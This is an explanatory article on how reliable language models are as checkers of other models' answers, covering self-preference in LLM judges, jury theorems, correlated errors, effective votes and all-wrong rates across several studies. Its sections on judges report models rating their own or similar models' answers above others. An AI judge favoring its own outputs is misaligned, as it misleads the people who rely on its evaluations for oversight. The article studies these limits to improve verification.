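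The study's family labels are also loose. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, and it treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although Alibaba made both. Some models counted as unrelated are therefore closely related, which could hide part of the effect of family. However, family has only a small effect on how often two models accept the same false claim.

### Do models favor answers like their own?

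In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries without telling the models who wrote them. All three favored their own summaries, and GPT-4 could identify its own with 74% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the better the models recognized them, the more they favored them. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but said that the correlation alone could not prove it.

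Judges also favor other models that resemble them, so using a different model as the judge does not remove the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions. They measured similarity as how much two models' answers agreed beyond the chance agreement expected from their accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks, depending on the judge.

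A model's preference for its own answers is justified if they are better. In Chen and colleagues' math comparisons where exactly one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

That 86% may not show strong bias, because it comes from questions the judge had already failed to answer correctly, and the judge may not know which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% of being the better one and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the 19-point difference reflects a preference for its own.

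Across all their tests, only 10% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Small models lower that average because several of them supported other models' wrong answers more than their own. For Qwen2.5-72B, 31% to 40% of the effect remained on math, exam questions and code, although each figure is based on at most 50 wrong answers. Chen and colleagues had found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but with the correction its effect was inconsistent, and it seemed to make Qwen models more biased.

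*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined judges' bias towards their model family rather than towards their own text. A judge may rightly prefer its family's answers because they are better, so the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In all four open families tested, the family's own judge supported those answers more than other judges did, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also much more predictable to it. Adjusting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, so familiar wording may explain much of it.

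Recent frontier models show a similar preference for their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practicing physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that it comes from style or reasoning habits rather than from favoring their own names. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so we can't tell whose rankings were more accurate.

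A judge that ranks its own answers too high may still score them lower than other judges do. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen because a strict judge may give every answer a low score and still rank its own near the top. Estimating confidence in a single answer therefore requires measuring how often the checker accepts right and wrong answers from the model that wrote it, which can't be worked out from the checker's rankings.

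### Training a checker on another model's mistakes

A checker can also learn what a particular model's mistakes look like. In *Improving VQA Reliability*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for questions about images. They labeled Qwen2-VL-7B's answers correct, uncertain or wrong, and trained a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to predict the label from the question, the image and the answer. The confidence score is the probability that the second model gives to the word "correct".

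This checker has two trained versions. In the first, training changed only the part that connects images to text, while in the second it also changed the language model. The final score gives the first version a weight of one quarter and the second a weight of one half. The remaining quarter goes to two small classifiers, which mainly use the answering model's internal activity.

The system was tested on how many questions it could answer while keeping its risk at 0.5%. With the two classifiers alone, it could answer 37.9%. Adding the first trained checker raised this to 43.1%, and adding the second raised it to 45.7%. The method won a 2025 competition on reliable answers to questions about images.

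The checker came from the same developer as the answering model and was weaker on a standard set of image questions, getting 76% right by itself compared with 83%. Its training may have taught it which kinds of answers the other model tends to get wrong, even where it couldn't have given the right answer itself. But Wu and colleagues don't report results for the same checker without training, so the improvement may come partly from just having a second model. A trained checker also needs labeled answers to learn from, and probably new ones whenever the answering model changes.

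## Why would several checkers catch more errors than one?

A checker can't catch a mistake that it makes itself, so several checkers can catch more errors than one if some are right where others are wrong. Each reason to expect this depends on a condition that language models may not meet.

### Independent votes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the oldest argument to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Under his jury theorem, a majority choosing between two alternatives is right more often than a single voter if the voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right.

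Suppose three models independently answer yes-or-no questions, each with 70% accuracy. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such models the majority is right 90% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of models grows. But voting lowers accuracy when each model is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

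Models' errors are independent if a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Errors can fail to be independent even when the models don't see one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who don't influence each other may still have common causes for their votes, such as the same evidence, concepts or distracting noise. For language models, common causes could include overlapping training text, the wording of the question and the documents in the prompt.

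In an invented example, three quarters of the questions are plain, and each model gets 90% of them right. The rest are misleading, perhaps because they touch on popular misconceptions, and each model gets only 10% of those right. Average accuracy is 70%, and the models' errors are independent within each kind of question. But a majority of three is right only 74% of the time and a majority of nine 75%. Adding more models can't raise accuracy further, because the vote already removes almost all the errors on plain questions and almost all the correct answers on misleading ones.

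Treating the two kinds of question separately can restore independence, but then the models no longer have a better than even chance of answering the misleading ones correctly. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and says the two conditions are almost never justified together.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, derive a similar limit. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. A larger jury is more likely to interpret the evidence as well as anyone could, but the evidence still points to the wrong person. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Condorcet's result would need each new juror to bring separate evidence. By the same logic, a model that consults a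 different source may help more than another model that reads the same page.

### Right answers coincide, wrong ones scatter

Agreement is more informative when a question has more than two possible answers, as many do. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) explains that voting among repeated samples assumes that correct reasoning is more likely to converge than incorrect reasoning.

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the jury theorem to questions with many options. They showed that the right answer is the most likely to win if voters are independent and each is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. If wrong votes are spread evenly, each voter only needs to be right more than 1/k of the time on a question with k options. In one of their calculations, 51 voters each have a 35% chance of choosing the right answer out of five and at most a 20%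 chance of choosing any particular wrong one. The right answer wins 88% of the time.

The result depends on how the wrong votes are spread as well as on how accurate the voters are. If each of 51 voters is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 77% of the time when the most popular wrong answer gets 30% of votes, but only about 60% of the time when it gets 35%.

The argument also applies to two models. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. On a four-option question with evenly spread wrong choices, two wrong models pick the same option a third of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time. They therefore agree 52% of the time in all, and are right in 0.49 / 0.52 = 94% of those cases. In general:

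P(right, given agreement) = R / (R + W × s)

Here R is the chance that both models are right, W is the chance that both are wrong, and s is the chance that two wrong answers coincide. On a two-option question, s is 1 because there is only one wrong answer. The result is 0.49 / 0.58 = 84%.

Now suppose the models are both wrong on 20% of questions, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those questions. Each model is still wrong on 30% of questions, so both are right on 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 60%. When they agree, they are right 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.12) = 83% of the time. The table compares the three cases. Its last column gives the AUROC if agreement is the only confidence signal for one model's answer.

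| Case | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree | One model's accuracy when they disagree | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, independent errors | 52% | 94% | 44% | 0.80 |
| Two options, independent errors | 58% | 84% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Four options, overlapping errors | 72% | 83% | 36% | 0.73 |

The models with overlapping errors agree most often, but their agreement is the least reliable. Someone without the right answers can measure only how often the models agree, so they might take the 72% as a good sign.

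Models can also agree when a question has no single right answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, and 94% of the replies were "oak". The same preference appeared without the one-word limit. Correctness can't explain this agreement, since "pine" would be just as correct. Two models that don't know an answer may likewise guess the same familiar name, which makes s larger than if they guessed at random.

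### A different task, or a different model

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku grid. Even when checking is no easier, the checker may make different mistakes from the solver, because it starts with a finished answer and can look for contradictions.

This argument requires that the judge can detect the error in a way that doesn't depend on what caused it. For an equation, the judge can substitute the answer back in. But to check the year two countries signed a treaty, a judge without documents must rely on its memory, so a model that gave the wrong year will probably approve it when judging its own answer.

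A model with different training may give the right year. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) includes an example of this, a medical question about how substances move along nerve fibers. Four models from different developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right by three votes to one. A group with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong because almost all of its GPT models made the same mistake. The example was chosen to make this point, so it shows only that a weaker but more varied group can be right when a stronger one is wrong.

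They also proved that if errors were independent, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. In their analysis, overlapping errors are therefore the only reason to replace a strong model with a weaker one. Even then, the weaker model must correct enough of the shared mistakes to outweigh the mistakes it adds.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

False agreement occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate its rate from each checker's error rate and the correlation between their errors:

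False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second checkers accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the share that both would accept if their errors were independent. The second is the extra share that both accept because their errors are correlated.

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.30 × 0.218 = 2.0 percentage points (the correlation times the standard deviations of the two checkers' errors), for a total of about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the less accurate checker accepts every false claim that the more accurate one does. The correlation is then 0.69 rather than 1, because checkers with different error rates can't make exactly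 the same errors.

Out of 1,000 false claims, the more accurate checker accepts 50. If the checkers' errors are independent, the other checker rejects 45 of these, and each disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it rejects only about 25, and at the maximum possible correlation it rejects none. Each checker's error rate is the same in all three cases, so testing the checkers separately would not reveal the difference.

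A checker whose errors overlap less with the other's can still make the pair worse if it accepts too many false claims. Suppose a new checker replaces the one that accepts 5% of false claims. It lowers the correlation between the two checkers' errors from 0.3 to 0.1, but it accepts 20% of false claims. The share of false claims that both checkers accept then rises from 2.5% to 3.2%. For the pair to do as well as before, the new checker would have to accept no more than about 15% of false claims.

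Requiring both checkers to accept an answer also means rejecting more right answers. If each checker independently rejects 10% of right answers, together they reject 19%. They would reject only 10% if they always rejected the same ones, so independence increases false alarms.

### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

The overlap among three or more checkers can be summarized as an effective number of votes. This is the number of independent checkers that would give as much information as the actual panel. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same area often give similar answers, so 20 interviews in one village may give less information than 20 spread across a country. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) used this approach for clusters of respondents. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to language models and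 found that nine judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

The derivation compares how much an average varies. Suppose k votes each have variance v and an average correlation of r. Their average has a variance of v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of m independent votes has a variance of v / m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives:

Effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

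The panel counts as k votes when r is 0 and as one vote when r is 1. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so the panel cannot count as more than 1/r votes, however many checkers it has.

| Correlation | 3 checkers | 9 checkers | 100 checkers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from three checkers to nine adds less than one effective vote, and going from nine to 100 adds less than one more. Halving the correlation would double the maximum number of effective votes. The result also applies outside language models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

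The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is right. Turkmen and colleagues calculated a limit for accuracy itself. In their model, an error occurs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the scores are correlated because some questions are hard for every model. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible rule for combining their answers, the error rate can't fall below:

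Error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Here a is each model's accuracy, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, not between the errors. With 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the error rate can't fall below 23%. Nine independent models with the same accuracy would have an error rate of 10%.

### Errors that can't be corrected and errors that can't be seen

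Suppose three models each name a different wrong architect for the same bridge. A vote can't find the right architect because no model named them, but the user can see that the models disagree and look up the answer. If all three name the same wrong architect, the vote is still wrong, but the user sees no disagreement, and a confidence score based on agreement would be high.

If every model gets a question wrong, selecting one of their answers can't correct the error. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the accuracy of any selection method is therefore at most 1 minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The largest possible gain over the best model is that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. If the best model is wrong on 15% of questions and all the models are wrong on 5%, perfect selection would gain ten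 percentage points. A model that reads the others' answers and writes a new one could in principle exceed this limit.

Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of models don't determine the all-wrong rate when there are three or more models. In an invented example, two panels of three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both panels, each model gets 30 questions wrong, and each pair of models shares ten of those errors.

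| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 40 | 30 |
| One wrong | 30 | 60 |
| Two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Majority right | 70 | 90 |
| Right when unanimous | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The formula gives both panels 2.7 effective votes, and both are unanimous on 40 questions. Panel B is much better at correcting errors, because its majority is right on 90 questions, compared with 70 for Panel A. But Panel A is better at revealing errors, because whenever one of its models is wrong, at least one other disagrees. A panel that improves answers more can therefore be less useful for estimating confidence in them.

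*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows mathematically why comparing models' outputs can't reveal the errors they share. Each output is the true value plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own. Subtracting one output from another cancels both the true value and the shared error. For example, if a company has $100 million of debt and two models both overlook a $20 million loan, they might report $80 million and $81 million. Their answers nearly agree, but both are about $20 million too low. Gun compares the models to four witnesses who watched an event through the same window and all missed whatever was out of view.

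Gun tested four open models on 15,600 annual reports from US companies. The models looked for numerical limits in loan conditions, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. In one report, the limit appeared only in an attached loan agreement, so all four models would give the same wrong answer if the software counted only the main text. Counting the attachments raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so their agreement had given almost no sign of the missing limits.

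In another report, all four models found the limit, but the sentence stating it ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number and header, so the software couldn't match them to the source and discarded all four findings. It would probably have discarded the same finding from any additional models.

Statistical analysis of the answers can't solve this problem. Gun fitted a standard model that estimates accuracy from patterns of agreement, and it put the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong at less than 1 in 10,000. But when two other language models read a sample of the full reports, they found limits in enough of them to put the actual error rate at about 5%.

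Some errors that two checkers share can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two checkers to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. In the paper's example, two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of these, they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers look the same as if they had agreed on the truth. Finding those errors takes outside evidence, such as a reliable source or a direct calculation.

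## How often do models make the same mistake?

When two language models get the same multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Agreement there averaged 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

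This rate is s in the earlier formula for how likely two agreeing models are to be right. For two independent models that are each right 70% of the time, raising s from one third to 0.6 lowers the accuracy of their shared answers from 94% to 90%. Accuracy falls further if the models also tend to fail on the same questions, which s doesn't measure because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

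Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models are associated with shared errors. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The predicted agreement rate was 60% for an average pair from different companies, but 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

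Two strong models from different companies may share more wrong answers than two mediocre models from the same company. Strong models make fewer careless errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors may come from questions with a plausible wrong option. Faulty answer keys would also make strong models appear to share more errors, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

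Models from different companies can still make almost all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Someone who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could have discovered this only by comparing their errors on questions with known answers.

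### A panel of nine judges

Kohli's panel of nine models from 2024 and 2025 was worth only about two independent votes. Two of the models came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair of sentences, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The 1,000 pairs included equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the labelers.

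The judges got 28% to 36% of the pairs wrong, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The effective number of votes was therefore 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Kohli repeated the test with other sentences (SNLI) and with two other tasks, choosing the more likely of two explanations (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better of two chatbot replies (RewardBench).

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
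|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others on items of similar difficulty.

The vote matched the best judge on MNLI and did worse on the other tests. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel would have raised its accuracy by up to 1.3 points. But you need known answers to identify the best judge, which was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The average judge got 67.5% on MNLI, so someone who didn't know which judges were better would still have done better to take the vote than to pick a judge at random.

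Agreement among the judges also helped predict whether the majority label was right. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would give a coverage of 32% and a risk of 9%, compared with a risk of 28% for accepting every majority verdict. As a yes-or-no confidence signal, unanimity has an AUROC of about 0.65. But a unanimous verdict warrants much less confidence than nine independent votes would. About one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the votes were independent.

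Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' output more random hardly changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason in writing first raised it to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Reasoning may also have led the judges to read the sentences more strictly than most people do, which this test would count as an error.

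### When the human majority defines the truth

Suppose the first sentence is "A man is walking a dog in the park" and the second is "The man owns the dog". The second doesn't strictly follow from the first, but 55 people out of 100 might say it does and the other 45 might choose "neither". If the majority answer is treated as correct, nine models that all choose "neither" would count as nine errors. This would raise the measured correlation between the models' errors, even though their answer is defensible.

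All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs, and many of those pairs were disputed, like this invented one. Of the 51, 36 were in the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and for 22, the most common label got less than half of the annotators' votes. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

Ambiguity explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. RewardBench, which has a fixed correct answer for each item, gave the lowest figure of the four tests. Kohli estimated that a panel of human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets with human labels. That comparison favors people because their own majority defines what counts as an error.

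The same problem arises when models agree with one another more than with people. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to classify why the student had gone wrong in each of 100 excerpts from online math tutoring. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the labels two human raters had settled on. The majority vote of the three models scored 0.57 against the human labels, no better than the best single model.

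The human labels are open to question too, because the raters disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts before discussing them. But some of the models' shared errors are clear. In one excerpt, the student's answer broke off partway through, so the raters recorded that there was too little information for a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a misunderstanding of the underlying concept. The raters withheld a diagnosis in 21 excerpts, while each model did so in only 9 or 10. When there isn't enough evidence to answer a question, models may agree because they all tend to answer anyway.

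### Pairing models from different developers

Choosing a checker from another developer has only a small measured benefit in reducing shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was 0.44 for each of the two pairs that shared a developer and averaged 0.39 for the other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

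In a larger study, Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true, without reasoning first. The researchers read each verdict both from the probability the model gave to "Yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

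With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement, the share of false claims that both probes accepted, barely changed, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Lower correlation helped so little because about half of false agreement came from the product of the two models' error rates, which correlation doesn't affect. The cross-family pairs also contained weaker models on average, because two of the five families had only one model each, and those two were less accurate. Without those two families, error rates were about equal in same-family and cross-family pairs. With the first type of probe, moving from same-family to cross-family pairs then raised the product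 of the error rates from 4.9% to 5.1% of false claims and lowered the part due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8%, so total false agreement fell by about one percentage point.

False agreement varied far more than that between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Testing a particular pair on relevant questions is therefore much more useful than knowing who made the models.

Accuracy affected false agreement more than model family did. The models' direct answers leaned heavily towards "Yes", so the researchers adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did. False agreement was then 13.3% with direct answers and 9.1% with the first type of probe. Almost all of the improvement came from lower error rates, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the direct answers. Even with probes, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

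### What opposite claims reveal

All these measurements require known answers, which a user seeking a second opinion usually doesn't have. The check with opposite claims proposed by Gorbett and colleagues doesn't require them. Counting the pairs in which both models accept both claims gives a guaranteed minimum for how often they agree on a false claim, even if their errors aren't independent.

The guarantee holds only if the claims are exact opposites. "The company made a profit in 2024" and "The company made a loss in 2023" can both be true, so two models that accept both may be right. Gorbett and colleagues took their pairs from the datasets or built them from templates. In everyday use, someone would have to write the opposite claims, and badly written ones could make correct answers look like errors.

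With the adjusted direct answers, the check detected 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false. The check could establish, without known answers, that at least 2% to 11% was false.

The count misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A low count therefore doesn't show that shared mistakes are rare. Models trained to treat opposites consistently would score close to zero however often they were wrong together. For the same reason, the answers can't provide a useful upper limit on how often the models make the same mistake.

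The researchers also took the claims that both models had accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. The detector used both models' internal activity, so someone who can only send questions to a closed model couldn't use it. With the first type of probe, its AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from its training dataset but only about 0.64 on unseen datasets. With the second type, it was about 0.66 on unseen datasets. The detector did worse than chance on some combinations of models and datasets, so it had partly learned quirks of particular datasets.

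The detector did slightly better using one model's activity instead of two, if the researchers picked the better model. A simpler score, based on how close the less certain of the two probes was to changing its verdict, reached 0.71 with the first type of probe and 0.77 with the second. This score needed no examples of false agreement and beat the detector on unfamiliar datasets.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

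For a larger pool, the all-wrong rate matters as well as the overlap between pairs. Chen measured this rate with up to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. The table's 95% intervals are wide because the counts are small.

| Test | Questions | Every model wrong | All-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
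| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3%) |
| GPQA, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

All 67 models took the MATH-500 test. The best model answered 83.6% of the questions correctly, and on 94.8% of them at least one model was correct. Choosing among the models' answers, by a vote or otherwise, could therefore gain at most 11.2 percentage points over the best model. All 67 models were wrong on the remaining 5.2% of questions, so any smaller panel drawn from them would have an all-wrong rate of at least 5.2% on the same test.

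The rate may be somewhat inflated. Leading models had already scored above 95% on MATH-500 in 2025, so a best score of 83.6% suggests that some good answers were marked wrong because of the test conditions or the grading. An error in the answer key would make every correct answer to that question look wrong. Chen's measure also counts cases where the models give different wrong answers, and a user might notice that disagreement.

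The two GPQA results differ mainly because of the format. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, the number that every model missed rose from none to ten. Multiple choice lets a large pool benefit from lucky guesses. If the 52 models in the multiple-choice test had each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question would be less than one in a million. An all-wrong rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that some model knew each answer, and nobody could tell from the answers alone which model had guessed right. The five language models that graded the free responses mostly agreed with one another, but if they all tended to reject correct answers with unusual wording, the all-wrong rate would be too high.

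The earlier two-panel example showed that pairwise correlations don't determine the all-wrong rate. Chen's explanation is that there are some questions every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of questions and each model independently errs on 10% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 6.0% of questions, three models on 5.1%, and 67 models on 5.0%. Adding models soon makes coincidental shared errors negligible, but it can't bring the all-wrong rate below 5%.

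How often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to distinguish this situation from a general tendency to err on similar questions. Under a general tendency, each additional model has some chance of being right, so the all-wrong rate falls towards zero as the pool grows. Chen fitted a standard statistical model of this tendency to the MATH-500 data. It predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, and a more detailed version that used each pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. The measured rate was more than twice as high. The prediction was accurate for two models but became worse as Chen added more. The all-wrong rate therefore has to be measured directly on questions with known answers.

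### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 audit by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The majority vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best. The researchers nevertheless conclude that voting doesn't help, because the models fail on the same questions. Correlated errors clearly matter, since a majority vote of 15 independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would be right roughly 98% of the time. But the vote also gave equal weight to models with accuracies as low as 58%.

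Manrique and colleagues found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is much higher than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm, but the two figures may not be comparable because Manrique and colleagues don't explain exactly how they calculated theirs. If the 87% is the average share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

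There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and these errors may be partly due to the questions. One referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a concrete option instead. Many of the shared errors in an all-wrong rate may similarly come from the questions, and a better or more diverse set of models would not remove them.

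The models' answers also clustered by ability more than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is limited evidence of shared mistakes because the comparison included correct answers, and two models that are each right about 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they never make the same mistake.

### How a shared pipeline causes shared error

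Gun's audit of November 2026 traced the causes of errors shared by four models that searched annual reports for limits in loan conditions. Two other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, checked their work by reading 420 of the reports in full. These two models confirmed the limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four had found one, and found a limit in 16 of the 220 reports where all four had found none.

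The difference makes sense because, to report a limit, a model had to quote the sentence that stated it, and the software checked that the quotation appeared in the text. Four positive answers therefore meant that the software had verified a quotation from each model. A model that found no limit had nothing to quote, so four negative answers could simply mean that no model had seen the right page.

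Eleven of the 16 misses came from the 60 reports with a loan agreement attached, and five came from the other 160. Gun's sample contained more reports with attachments than is typical. After correcting for this and including 50 misses already known from another check, Gun estimates that about 5% of unanimous negatives were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that contained one.

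All 16 misses came from steps that the four models shared. Before any model read a report, software used keywords to select passages, typically about 12% of the text. In five cases it left out the passage with the limit, so no model saw it. In eight cases, Gun wanted to count the limit, but the prompt didn't ask the models to record that kind of information as a limit. For example, some loan conditions take effect only when borrowing passes a certain level, and the prompt treated that level as background information. In two cases, the report stated the limit as a formula, but the software counted only plain numbers. The last case was the sentence split across two pages, which the models found but the software discarded.

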